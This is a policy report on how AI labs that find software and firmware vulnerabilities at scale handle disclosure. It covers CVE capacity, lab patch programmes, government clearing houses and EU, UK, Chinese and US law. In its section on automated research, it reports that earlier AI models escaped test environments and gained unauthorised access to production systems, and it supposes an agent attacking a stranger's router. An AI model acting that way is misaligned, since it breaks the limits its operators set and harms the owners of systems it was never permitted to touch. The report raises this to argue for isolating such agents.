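FIRST, which maintains CVSS, forecast in February that 2026 would bring 59,427 new CVE records. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) gives the 90% interval as 30,012 to 117,673. In June, FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000, according to SecurityBrief US. The total had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). If the year's average pace continues, it will reach about 113,000 by the end of December, near the top of the February interval.

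AI labs account directly for little of this. VulnCheck found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, attributed some of the early growth to the assignment of CVE numbers to existing GitHub advisories that had lacked them.

The labs' share could grow quickly. In the spring, VulnCheck counted only 40 records crediting Anthropic. If all 37,966 of one lab's candidates became CVE records, they would equal more than a third of this year's total. Most won't, because someone has to confirm each flaw first. That slow review delays reports, but it also protects the numbering system from a flood of new records.

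Issuing a CVE number takes little work compared with deciding whether the flaw is real, new and in the right organisation's scope. The CVE Program acknowledges that labs may find flaws at a scale its processes "were not designed to absorb". Forum participants reported backlogs in publishing records. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 by August, which Ficorilli believed was the most any CNA had published in a year.

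By then, the CVE Program had admitted OpenAI and Anthropic to its pilot for AI labs. Their admission moves work from the CNAs of last resort to the labs, which have the resources to do it. It won't settle who gets credit or what to do when two labs report the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the board asked a small group to review those questions in August.

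The programme's leaders disagree about whether this will be enough. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA told the Black Hat conference that CVE "will find a way to scale". Katie Noble, a CVE board member who works at Intel, said the next day that she did not think it could keep up. Both may be right, because more CNAs can issue more numbers, but coordination still depends on a few experienced people.

CISA's vulnerability team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time in August. Anthropic had 1,452 unacknowledged reports in November, about four times that caseload. The comparison is rough because one case can cover many flaws in the same project. Still, if Anthropic passed every unacknowledged report to CISA after 15 days, as its new policy would allow, it could overwhelm the team. Labs should agree on a reporting pace with coordinators as well as vendors, and pay for extra staff if they want to report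 faster.

The US National Vulnerability Database has already cut back. NIST processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind (NIST, 2026). "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). In April 2026, NIST restricted new scores and product lists to its priority categories. It also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled" and stopped routinely writing its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one.

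The missing product lists matter for firmware. A water plant may use software that checks its inventory of controllers against the database. If a record doesn't identify the affected controller in a form the software can read, the plant may get no warning. Users can email NIST to request the data for a particular record, but that won't work for thousands of flaws.

A lab that assigns its own CVE numbers should therefore complete the records itself, including the affected models, firmware versions and a severity score that someone has checked. The CVE Program already requires much of this in the pilot. It also encourages labs to examine products from suppliers that are unresponsive or aren't CNAs. Many small router makers fit that description, and they are among the vendors least able to handle 200 reports.

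| | One researcher | AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to one vendor | Usually one or a few | Possibly hundreds, at once or at an agreed pace |
| Main limit on reporting | Finding the flaws | Checking them, and the vendor's capacity to fix them |
| Who checks a finding first | The researcher | Outside reviewers, or the vendor if the lab sends it unchecked |
| Start of the deadline | Often soon after discovery | When the report leaves the lab's queue, possibly months after discovery |
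| Unfixed flaws published after 30 days, with Larkfield fixing 5 a week | None, if Larkfield starts at once | 179 of 200 |
| Duplicate reports | Mostly of other people's findings | Also of the lab's own |
| What a thief could take | A few flaws | Thousands of candidates and confirmed flaws, some with proofs of concept |
| Work for the CVE system | An occasional request | A steady load that justifies making the lab a CNA |

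## What can a lab do that a single researcher cannot?

A lab can use the same models that produce 200 reports for Larkfield to write some of the fixes, and it decides who may use those models first. It also has the money and contacts to bring vendors, security companies and governments together before a flaw becomes public. Few individual researchers can do any of this. Under several recent proposals, labs would do more than send a private report.

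### Sending a fix with the report

Custom only requires a finder to describe the flaw, but Anthropic also tries to include a patch or a workaround. Its commercial scanner, Claude Security, illustrates how a model can get from a flaw to a patch. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, the model reads a project's source code and traces how data moves between files. For each finding, it gives its confidence, the severity, steps to reproduce the flaw and instructions for a targeted patch. SecurityWeek notes that a person has to approve any fix before deployment.

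OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits offer open-source projects something similar (OpenAI, *Patch the Planet*, 2026). Engineers check the models' findings, merge duplicates and develop patches before a maintainer sees anything. More than 30 projects have joined, including curl and Python, according to SecurityWeek. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 pull requests and 51 issues (entries in a project's list of problems) across 19 projects in the first week.

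This moves work from volunteers to engineers at Trail of Bits and OpenAI. But the figures cover everything the engineers sent, some of which maintainers may have rejected. The EDK II fix was merged quickly, which is slightly better evidence, although AMI's pull request may explain the speed.

The two labs have drawn opposite conclusions about deadlines from AI-written patches. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left timelines open partly because models were getting better at writing patches but would also find more flaws and harder ones. Anthropic now argues that vendors need less time because fixes no longer move at human speed. That holds where writing the patch is the slow part, but firmware patches usually take longer to test than to write.

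Skipping tests can also do harm. In one week of November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US aviation regulator, among others. In *Bugmageddon?*, Hendrix and Faler (2026) cite these outages as a sign that the rush to patch is breaking systems. An administrator can usually reverse a bad update to a website, but may have to replace a router that no longer starts.

### Free scans for projects that qualify

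Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on 8 October 2026 to get findings to maintainers without waiting for human review. Projects that opt in receive free periodic scans by the company's strongest models, and the reports go straight to the maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) supports the idea with results from CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities. Models found under 20% of the flaws in the test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. These results are evidence that models find real flaws, but a project also needs to know how many false reports it will have to read. Curl's maintainers rejected more than half of the 34 reports they published.

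Anthropic pays for the computing, but maintainers still have to spend time on the reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as suitable for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service accepts established projects with a critical effect on infrastructure and users' security. The volunteer who maintains Larkfield's web server might qualify because so many routers contain his code, but he is the kind of maintainer who can't keep up with the reports.

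Eligible maintainers can also apply for six free months of Anthropic's Claude Ultra subscription. In August 2026, Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a Defender Advantage Fund. According to The Next Web (2026), the grants will go towards patching live flaws in widely used projects, automating that work so that others can copy it, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. But the credits only pay for using Claude, and a volunteer maintainer may need spare time more than computing.

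### When the source code is private

A patch to an open-source project may not fit the firmware built on it. Larkfield may have copied the web server years ago and altered it since. OSS Scanner typically doesn't scan altered copies, known as forks, unless they are distinct enough to qualify on their own. The lab could write a version of the patch for Larkfield's copy, as Anthropic did for older releases of EDK II, but the lab would have to know which version Larkfield started from and what has changed.

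The lab has only a decompiled binary of the code that Larkfield wrote itself. It can point to the missing length check and suggest the lines to add, but it can't build the firmware without Larkfield's source code, the chip maker's development kit and the settings for each model. If the router accepts only firmware with Larkfield's digital signature, only Larkfield can release the fixed version.

Larkfield could instead run the model on its own code. Claude Security uses Claude Mythos 5 to scan "code you own" and returns findings without giving the customer direct use of the model. But Larkfield would have to let Anthropic's service read its source code, and its contract with the chip maker might forbid that for parts of the kit. It would also have to pay, because the scanner is a product for business customers and Anthropic's free programmes are mostly for open-source projects. A lab that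 sends a small firmware vendor dozens of reports should give the vendor free access to its scanner until the vendor has dealt with the reports.

The lab can also test the fix without the source code. Once Larkfield has trial firmware, the lab can install it on the router it already bought, repeat the original attack, and have an agent look for ways around the fix. For a vendor with three engineers, this testing is probably more useful than a suggested patch.

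### Who gets the finding tool first

A lab decides who may use its new model, subject to any power governments have over releases. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, under Project Glasswing. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* compares this with OpenAI's Daybreak initiative, in which selected researchers use a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Restricting access is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have a model as good.

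The partners found thousands of flaws, but a head start only helps those who can fix what they find. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos found, according to Hendrix and Faler. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Quincy Castro, the security chief of Chainguard, as saying that banks had contacted his company because the models had found flaws the banks were "not equipped to fix". Much of the work of fixing flaws therefore falls on the partners, and nobody can say how many attacks the head start prevented.

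Four employees of Comcast, an American internet provider, object to letting labs choose their partners. In an article published by Aspen Digital, Garg, Chernow, Dev and Davis propose "Responsible Advanced Access", a set of public rules modelled on coordinated disclosure. They argue that predictable disclosure rules led to faster fixes and gave researchers some legal protection, and they expect the same from rules on access to models.

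They see three risks in private selection:

- No lab knows all the technology in power grids, factories and communications networks, so whole sectors may go without access until attackers have similar tools.
- A company with early access gains a commercial advantage over its competitors, and those left out can't tell whether the reason was risk or connections.
- If labs release capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them, the haste adds to the costs and risks for everyone else.

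They want the rules to state who is eligible, what participants must do, the order in which access widens, who coordinates, and what happens to anyone who misuses that access. They don't think this needs licences or heavy regulation. Labs would pay for oversight and security, and infrastructure operators would bear the cost of fixing flaws sooner. They suggest governments may have to help, as some have by funding repairs at scale.

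The comparison with disclosure is imperfect. A researcher who finds a flaw in the R2 should clearly tell Larkfield first, but with a general tool for finding flaws, every vendor has some claim to go first, so somebody has to rank them. Garg and colleagues would favour organisations whose disruption would harm national security, the economy or public safety, and those whose technology is especially likely to yield useful findings. An internet provider such as Comcast would do well on the first test. Larkfield would probably fail it because the country could manage without the company, even though an attacker who controlled a million of its routers could do great damage.

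A fairer test would consider how many devices are in use and what an attacker could do with them. Labs could still reasonably withhold their strongest models from small companies that can't protect their access, because a stolen account could give an attacker the same model. Labs can share findings without sharing the model, either through a scanner like Claude Security or through the security vendors that build OpenAI's models into their own products. Small device makers need this more than large ones and are less likely to have the budget for it.

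### OpenAI's plan and the PHP flaws

Finding and fixing the PHP flaws of 2026 took a larger group than one researcher could easily have assembled. Calif found the first with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under the Patch the Planet programme, and PHP's maintainers led the fixes. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI led a coalition for two months in which companies such as Wiz and Cloudflare helped prepare protections before disclosure.

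Then an early leak and Chainguard's release of the patch before the agreed time broke the secrecy. PHP shipped emergency fixes on 21 October. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that many sites went offline before the fixes as a precaution. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) names the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among those that limited access. Krazit considered the process a model of cooperation until "the moment of truth".

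OpenAI used this experience to develop a five-stage plan for critical flaws in widely used software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the plan, and the table applies it to the Larkfield R2 and to a pump controller at a water plant.

| OpenAI's stage | Larkfield's router | Pump controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix | Larkfield builds it; the lab can attack the trial firmware | The vendor builds it and also tests it with the plant's certified configuration |
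| 2. Give affected organisations a head start | Other brands that use the web server | Other vendors that use the component, and companies that monitor plant networks |
| 3. Bring in government | A national coordinator, mainly to reach other brands | A national coordinator and the agencies responsible for water |
| 4. Tell more distributors, providers and operators | Internet providers that supply the router | Plant operators, who can isolate the controller |
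| 5. Release the patch, publish guidance and help people install it | Automatic update, if the router has one | Help with workarounds until the next shutdown |

The first stage transfers well to firmware. It includes using frontier models to look for related flaws and ways around the patch, which a lab can also do on a finished binary. The second stage is harder to transfer. For PHP, a security company could write filters that block an attack before it reaches a website. Filtering can also protect a plant's controller, but not the R2. OpenAI recommends such controls where a patch would disrupt an essential service, once someone has verified them.

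OpenAI would decide whom to tell early by weighing an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Router makers need longer than almost anyone, which is a reason to tell them first. But many would handle sensitive information badly, and each one added to the list makes a leak more likely. A sensible compromise is to give a small vendor the corrected code and a test, and share the working exploit only with those who have to build filters. OpenAI's plan allows for this, since each participant gets only what its job requires.

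Maintainers have the final say on who gets early notice. Larkfield would have to decide for its own code, and it may not want its competitors or customers to know. The volunteer who maintains a shared component can't be expected to rank dozens of device makers, so a coordinator should do that for him.

Firmware lags furthest behind other software at the last stage, installing the update. A website's administrator can install a PHP update within hours, and the companies in OpenAI's coalition could advise thousands of administrators at once, but no lab can talk every household through a router update.

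The PHP case is weak evidence that the plan works, because OpenAI wrote the plan afterwards. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there was no sign of mass exploitation. The preparation may have helped, but so may the sites' decision to go offline, which hurt their owners and readers. OpenAI and its partners contributed staff, and PHP's maintainers did much of the urgent work.

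OpenAI also asked for views on whether governments or operators should use a flaw to patch systems that they own or manage but can no longer log in to. It imagines constantly scanning the whole internet and either alerting a site's owner or patching the system directly. Such scanning could reach abandoned routers whose owners will never read an advisory. But a failed firmware update can cut off a household's internet connection, so alerting owners through their internet provider would be a much safer start.

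### The lab sells the remedy

A lab gains from the urgency that its models create. Anthropic announced more than 500 flaws in open-source code in the same post that introduced Claude Code Security, a tool for finding such flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) described AI-written patches for browsers, network infrastructure and the Linux kernel alongside an update to the company's security product. In its account of PHP, OpenAI predicted that similar findings would "increase sharply in the coming months". It also sells both the cheaper models that it advises every organisation to use for broad coverage and the frontier models that it recommends for the hardest problems.

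Security companies and individual researchers also seek publicity, and a warning can be true even if the person giving it has something to sell. Unlike them, a lab also influences how much time vendors get. A router maker facing a 30-day deadline has more reason to buy an AI tool than one with 90 days. This gives Anthropic an incentive to set short deadlines, but it doesn't show that Anthropic shortened them to sell more. Anthropic also spends money on free scans and publishes figures showing how few of its findings maintainers have fixed, which a company interested only in publicity would probably leave out.

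The free offers also have a commercial side. A maintainer who builds a routine around six months of free access may have to pay to continue it, and credits cost the lab less than their face value if its prices exceed its running costs. The offers may still be worth accepting. A lab should accept fixes made with any tool, warn its customers no earlier than other affected vendors, and disclose any business relationship with a vendor it reports on. It should also announce fixes as prominently as findings, because owners can do very little with a launch post about 500 unfixed flaws.

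### A clearing house, and who would pay for it

Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, argues that AI is exposing decades of flaws left by an industry that put fast release ahead of secure design (article summary reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*). She therefore wants governments to take a larger role in disclosure, as part of a coordinated national and international effort with vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency response organisations. She also calls for faster repairs, large-scale coordination of patching and sustained investment in automated repair, and warns of the risk from unsupported older systems.

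Hathaway's diagnosis fits firmware well, but it leaves open who would pay. One reader of Schneier's blog found little in the article about how to solve the problem, and expected a large initial clean-up followed by far less work. Another asked why Hathaway gives the world 12 to 24 months to fix its flaws before malicious users find them. If the clean-up is temporary, a few years of emergency funding might be enough for software, but old controllers and routers would still need replacing, which automated repair can't do.

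The US government has built part of such a system. A June 2026 executive order directed the Treasury and CISA to set up a clearing house for flaws found with AI, and the White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. The software followed in August. According to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it receives reports, helps validate them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure. The law firm Wiley stresses in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* that Gold Eagle does not replace existing disclosure programmes.

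A clearing house could remove a lot of duplicate reports. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. In the EDK II case, a clearing house that held Google's May report could have put Google and Anthropic in touch in September, and Anthropic's patch could have gone out with Google's evidence of severity.

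But Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). At launch, the administration had not said how it would protect the data, and a central store of unfixed flaws would be an even better target for attackers than one lab's. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but expected Gold Eagle to give some help with deciding what to patch first. Claroty, which sells security for industrial equipment, hopes it will reduce duplicated work for operators of physical systems. Coordination alone won't give a water plant the engineers or the maintenance window it needs to install a fix.

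Poireault counts five industry schemes announced within about two months, including Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat and Akrites from the Linux Foundation. They concentrate on open-source software, and Lightwell serves Red Hat's business customers. These schemes may produce better components for routers, but somebody still has to add them to each model's firmware.

Labs should pay part of the bill for coordination, because their reports create much of the extra work. If the $35 million in Anthropic's fund were cash, it would employ 175 coordinators for a year at $200,000 each. Each large lab should make an annual payment into a common fund rather than pay for each report, which would reward labs for keeping flaws to themselves. A common fund would also make it harder for one lab to influence a coordinator that may have to publish against that lab's wishes. The fund could pay for people to trace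 components through device makers, and for a shared collection of routers and controllers on which small vendors could test their fixes.

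## What does the law require of the lab and the vendor?

In the EU, the UK and the US, an AI lab that finds a flaw in another company's router generally has no legal duty to tell anyone. Most duties fall on the companies that sell devices. The law affects the lab mainly through limits on how it may search firmware, and through governments' interest in the flaws it finds and the models it builds.

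### The EU's 24-hour rule

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most connected hardware and software that companies sell in the EU. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send:

- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning of the attacks, covering the product, the general nature of the flaw and what users can do
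- a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available

The manufacturer files these reports through a single website that ENISA runs. They go to ENISA and to one national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. The manufacturer must also warn affected users. If the manufacturer is slow, the CSIRT can warn them.

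The duty applies to any manufacturer whose product has been sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*. A Chinese router maker with EU customers has the same duty as a German one. Small companies must report too, although regulators can't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline.

The reporting duty covers products already on the market, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that it continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. This is useful for end-of-life routers, because the vendor doesn't have to fix them but must now report it when it learns that attackers are exploiting them.

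### Does a lab's report start the clock?

A flaw found by a lab usually doesn't trigger the vendor's duty to notify the authorities under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). That duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission, and a lab's attack on its own router doesn't count. The European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA* gives the example of an unfixed flaw that ethical hackers report through a vendor's reward programme. The vendor doesn't have to notify the authorities of that flaw if nobody has evidence of an attack.

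The table applies the same rules to the Larkfield R2, assuming that Larkfield sells it in the EU.

| What Larkfield learns | Must it notify the authorities? |
|---|---|
| A lab has found a flaw and taken over its own test router | No, but it may |
| A lab has found a flaw and has reliable evidence of an attack on a customer | Yes, within 24 hours |
| Attackers are exploiting the shared web server, and the R2 contains the same exploitable flaw | Yes |
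| Attackers are exploiting the shared web server, but the flaw can't be exploited in the R2 | No |
| Attackers are exploiting an R2 model that Larkfield stopped supporting | Yes |

A lab's report can therefore start the vendor's legal deadline if it includes evidence of an attack. The lab should say whether it has such evidence and describe it. If the report said only that a flaw "may be under attack", Larkfield's three engineers would have to work out within a day whether they have a legal duty.

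The lab can also voluntarily report any flaw to a national CSIRT or ENISA. Under the act, this creates no additional obligations for the lab, and notifying doesn't by itself increase its liability. But ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October 2026, says the website will accept voluntary reports only in a later phase. For now, a lab has to contact a CSIRT directly. If its report concerns an exploited flaw, the CSIRT must inform the manufacturer without undue delay.

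### What vendors will owe from December 2027

From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to deal with flaws "without delay", in proportion to the risk. The act sets no number of days, so it won't settle the argument over 30-day and 90-day deadlines. It also doesn't require a patch for every flaw. The European Commission gives the example of a router whose firmware includes a library with a buffer overflow but never calls the faulty code. In that case, the manufacturer may document the flaw and remove the library in its next regular release.

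If a lab sends 200 reports, Larkfield could lawfully postpone dealing with the flaws that attackers can't exploit, provided it can justify its assessment. A report that shows how outside input reaches the faulty code would make this decision much easier.

Manufacturers will have to support a product for at least five years, or for its expected period of use if that is shorter. The act lists routers and industrial control systems among products that often last longer and should get longer support. Consumer devices should normally install security updates automatically and let users opt out. The act exempts equipment from automatic updates if it is meant for industrial environments where they could interfere with operations. This exemption would cover many pump controllers.

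These wider duties generally cover products placed on the market from 11 December 2027. Older products are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, so most routers now in people's homes will fall under the reporting rules but have no guaranteed support period.

Under the act, a brand that sells a router under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if a contractor designed it. If Larkfield discovers a flaw in the volunteer's web server, it must tell him and share any fix it writes. The volunteer has no duties as a manufacturer if he doesn't make money from the code. These provisions don't require Larkfield to tell competing brands that use the same web server, so the lab or a coordinator still has to do that.

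A lab that contributes a patch to the web server doesn't become responsible for the project under the act. But if the lab substantially modified the firmware of an abandoned router and supplied the result commercially, it would take on a manufacturer's duties for at least the part it changed. This is another reason to send patches to maintainers instead of distributing firmware directly.

The Commission published guidance on the act in July 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11 2026* (2026) says the guidance is not binding, but that regulators are expected to use it to apply the rules consistently.

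### Britain requires an address and an end date

The UK has a narrower law for consumer products. The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) have been in force since 29 April 2024. They restrict default passwords and require manufacturers to publish two pieces of information that help people who find vulnerabilities.

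The PSTI Act requires the manufacturer to provide a contact point for security reports. According to techUK's *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT*, the manufacturer must also say when a reporter will receive an acknowledgement and progress updates, and must publish this information in English, free of charge and without asking for personal information. The manufacturer must also state the support period, which is the minimum time for which it will provide security updates, with an end date.

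The law sets no minimum support period and no deadline for fixing a flaw. Larkfield could promise only one year of updates and still comply, as long as it told customers. The regulations also don't cover a pump controller made for industrial use.

Still, the required contact point helps a lab, since many device makers don't publish one. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards can fine companies that break the rule up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, according to Cooley's *European Tech Regulation*. A lab that can't find the contact point for a router on sale in Britain should tell the regulator as well as a coordinator. The government is still reviewing how the regime works, and TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026) invited businesses to discuss its costs and problems with officials in August.

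### Reporting to a Chinese vendor

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. A vendor in China that learns of a flaw in its product must report the flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Unlike the EU rule, this applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw. The report must cover the affected models and versions, the flaw's technical characteristics and likely impact.

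So if a lab reports a flaw to a router maker in Shenzhen, the ministry should know about it two days later, probably long before a fix exists. The Chinese state could then have the details 88 days before foreign owners do under a 90-day embargo, or 28 days before under a 30-day embargo.

The ministry shares these reports with other government bodies. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that some of the information reaches organisations connected to China's Ministry of State Security, which conducts espionage. This is evidence that the security ministry has access to the information. It doesn't prove that the ministry has used a particular vulnerability report in an attack, but a lab has to plan for the possibility.

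The rules also bind finders in China. They generally may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's vendor. A researcher in Shanghai could therefore report a flaw in the R2 to Larkfield but not to CERT/CC. A lab's reviewers in China might be unable to lawfully share unpublished findings with the lab's coordinators abroad.

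In late 2021, Alibaba Cloud's engineers reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source logging library, to its maintainers. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, reportedly because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. The Chinese government can evidently penalize Chinese companies even when they follow ordinary disclosure practice.

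Avoiding Chinese brands wouldn't prevent the problem. If a contractor in China designed the Larkfield R2, Larkfield may have to tell the contractor about the flaw to get it fixed, and the contractor may then have to report it.

Telling the vendor is usually still the least bad choice, because only the vendor can release official firmware. If the lab published without telling the vendor, attackers would learn of the flaw before owners had new firmware. If it told no one, owners would remain exposed to anyone who found the flaw independently, including a Chinese agency with its own AI models.

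The lab can reduce the risk, though. Before it contacts the vendor, it should prepare a workaround and brief a coordinator and, for a widely used router, the internet providers that supply it. It should send enough detail to reproduce the flaw but leave out a polished exploit. The vendor's engineers or the ministry could probably build one, but the lab needn't do that work for them. Once it reports the flaw, the lab should assume that at least one government knows about it, and should hesitate to grant extensions.

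### Permission to search closed firmware

The lab first needs a lawful way to examine the firmware, most of which is proprietary. Anthropic's policy covers closed-source software only where the company has "appropriate authorization" for security research. The policy doesn't specify who can give it. The vendor might have to, but the device owner's permission might be enough for a test on a single router.

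US law doesn't always require the vendor's permission. The position depends on what the lab does:

| Action | Main legal issue in the US | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Decompile unencrypted firmware from the vendor's website | Copyright and licence terms | Often defensible as fair use, but the terms may forbid it |
| Break encryption that protects the firmware | Ban on bypassing copyright protection | Allowed for good-faith security research that meets the conditions |
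| Attack a router that the lab bought | Computer-misuse law | The lab can authorise access to its own device |
| Attack a stranger's router over the internet | Computer-misuse law | Generally illegal without permission |

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing the protection on copyrighted software. Its exemption for security research covers programs on a device that the researcher lawfully acquired, or on a computer whose owner has given permission. The researcher must access the program solely to test, investigate or correct security flaws in good faith, work in an environment designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to improve security.

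The US Copyright Office reconsiders the exemption every three years, and the current one runs until October 2027. The September 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the disclosure group disclose.io, reports four petitions to renew it and no opposition filed, so it predicts a straightforward renewal.

The exemption doesn't cancel a licence agreement. If Larkfield makes users promise on its download page not to reverse-engineer the firmware, it could sue those who do for breach of contract, and US courts have enforced such promises in some cases. EU law, by contrast, lets lawful users observe, study and test a program even if the licence forbids it, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors. But the court didn't give outsiders a general right to search any program for security flaws.

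The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under it. This policy protects a lab from federal prosecutors, but states have their own computer-misuse laws, and a vendor can still sue.

If Anthropic means that only the vendor can authorise research, its policy is stricter than US law for a router that Anthropic has bought. Its caution is understandable because many vendors could sue it, but requiring each vendor's consent would prevent most of the research on unresponsive vendors' products that the CVE Program's pilot encourages. Anthropic should say that buying a device is enough authorisation to analyse it offline where local law allows it, and keep the stricter rule for systems that other people operate.

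### Do the protections fit automated research?

Neither the US copyright exemption nor the Justice Department's policy is limited to individuals. The EU's act encourages member states not to prosecute security researchers and to exempt them from civil liability, and its wording there refers to "natural and legal persons", which includes companies. That encouragement isn't binding, so a lab has to check each country's law.

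The harder question is whether a lab's purpose qualifies for the copyright exemption, which requires access "solely" for good-faith security work. A researcher who opens up one router to look for flaws is plainly doing security research, but a lab may also want to measure its model, train the next one on the results and advertise its success. A vendor could argue that commercial training is a separate purpose. The lab could answer that the vulnerability search itself is genuine security research, and that the exemption requires only that the results be used "primarily" for security. This is not clearly settled, so a lab would be wise to keep firmware it unlocked for security research out of its general training data.

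In 2024, the Copyright Office refused an exemption for research into AI systems, such as tests for bias. That ruling is easy to misapply here because the Office did not decide whether an AI system may carry out security research on someone's behalf.

Agents may also exceed their operator's permission. According to the September *Policy Pulse*, Anthropic disclosed that earlier models had escaped their test environments in July and gained unauthorised access to production systems at three organisations. An agent that has found a router flaw might similarly try it on a stranger's router. The lab may have intended only a lawful test, and courts have little experience deciding whose intention counts when an agent goes further. The practical answer is to run firmware agents without internet access and let them attack only devices the lab owns.

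British law offers less protection. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and has no specific defence for good-faith research. The June issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes a draft defence that would cover only UK nationals with a particular professional charter, about 300 of 69,600 security professionals. It would protect scanning but not the work of AI agents. As of 3 September, a House of Lords committee had not yet reached an amendment that would require the government to report on whether researchers need a defence.

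Belgian law can protect people who test systems without permission, but only if they promptly report what they find to the affected organisation and the national cybersecurity centre. They also need the centre's consent to publish. A lab that relied on this protection could not set its own disclosure deadline.

### Flaws that governments keep

Governments also look for firmware flaws, and sometimes keep them secret for espionage or military operations. The US decides which ones to disclose through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose public rules date from November 2017. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a board that includes intelligence, defence, law enforcement, commerce and homeland security officials. The board weighs the harm to the product's users against the flaw's value to the government. If it decides to withhold a flaw, it is supposed to reconsider each year.

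The criteria can favor either disclosing a firmware flaw or withholding it. The board considers how likely others are to find the flaw, and the spread of AI agents makes that more likely, which favors disclosure. But the board also considers whether owners would install a patch. An agency could argue that disclosing a flaw in an abandoned router would help attackers and protect hardly anyone. It could make the same argument about many controllers, which is worrying because those may run water plants.

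The government publishes little about the results. For the 2023 fiscal year, US intelligence officials reported that agencies had disclosed 39 flaws through the process, including ten that had entered it in earlier years. They didn't say how many flaws the government kept secret.

The equities process binds government agencies, so labs don't have to submit their findings to it. The rules also exempt flaws that security researchers report to the government for prompt disclosure. This matters for Gold Eagle, the clearing house for flaws found with AI, because the executive order behind it gave a role to the National Security Agency (NSA), according to *Policy Pulse*. The NSA runs the secretariat of the equities process and also spies on foreign networks.

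Reporting to Gold Eagle in the United States is voluntary, unlike reporting in China. In both cases, though, a foreign vendor might reasonably ask who else will see a flaw before it is fixed. Before a lab sends the government an unfixed flaw, it should get written assurance that the government will use the information only to get the flaw fixed. It should also notify the vendor when it notifies the government. OpenAI should use its option of telling a government body instead of the vendor only when contacting the vendor would clearly put people at risk.

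The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives US companies, including AI labs, some protection from liability when they share information about security threats and vulnerabilities. In September, Congress extended the act only until 11 December 2026. If it lapses, company lawyers may become more cautious about sharing findings with the government and other companies.

### Government control over the models

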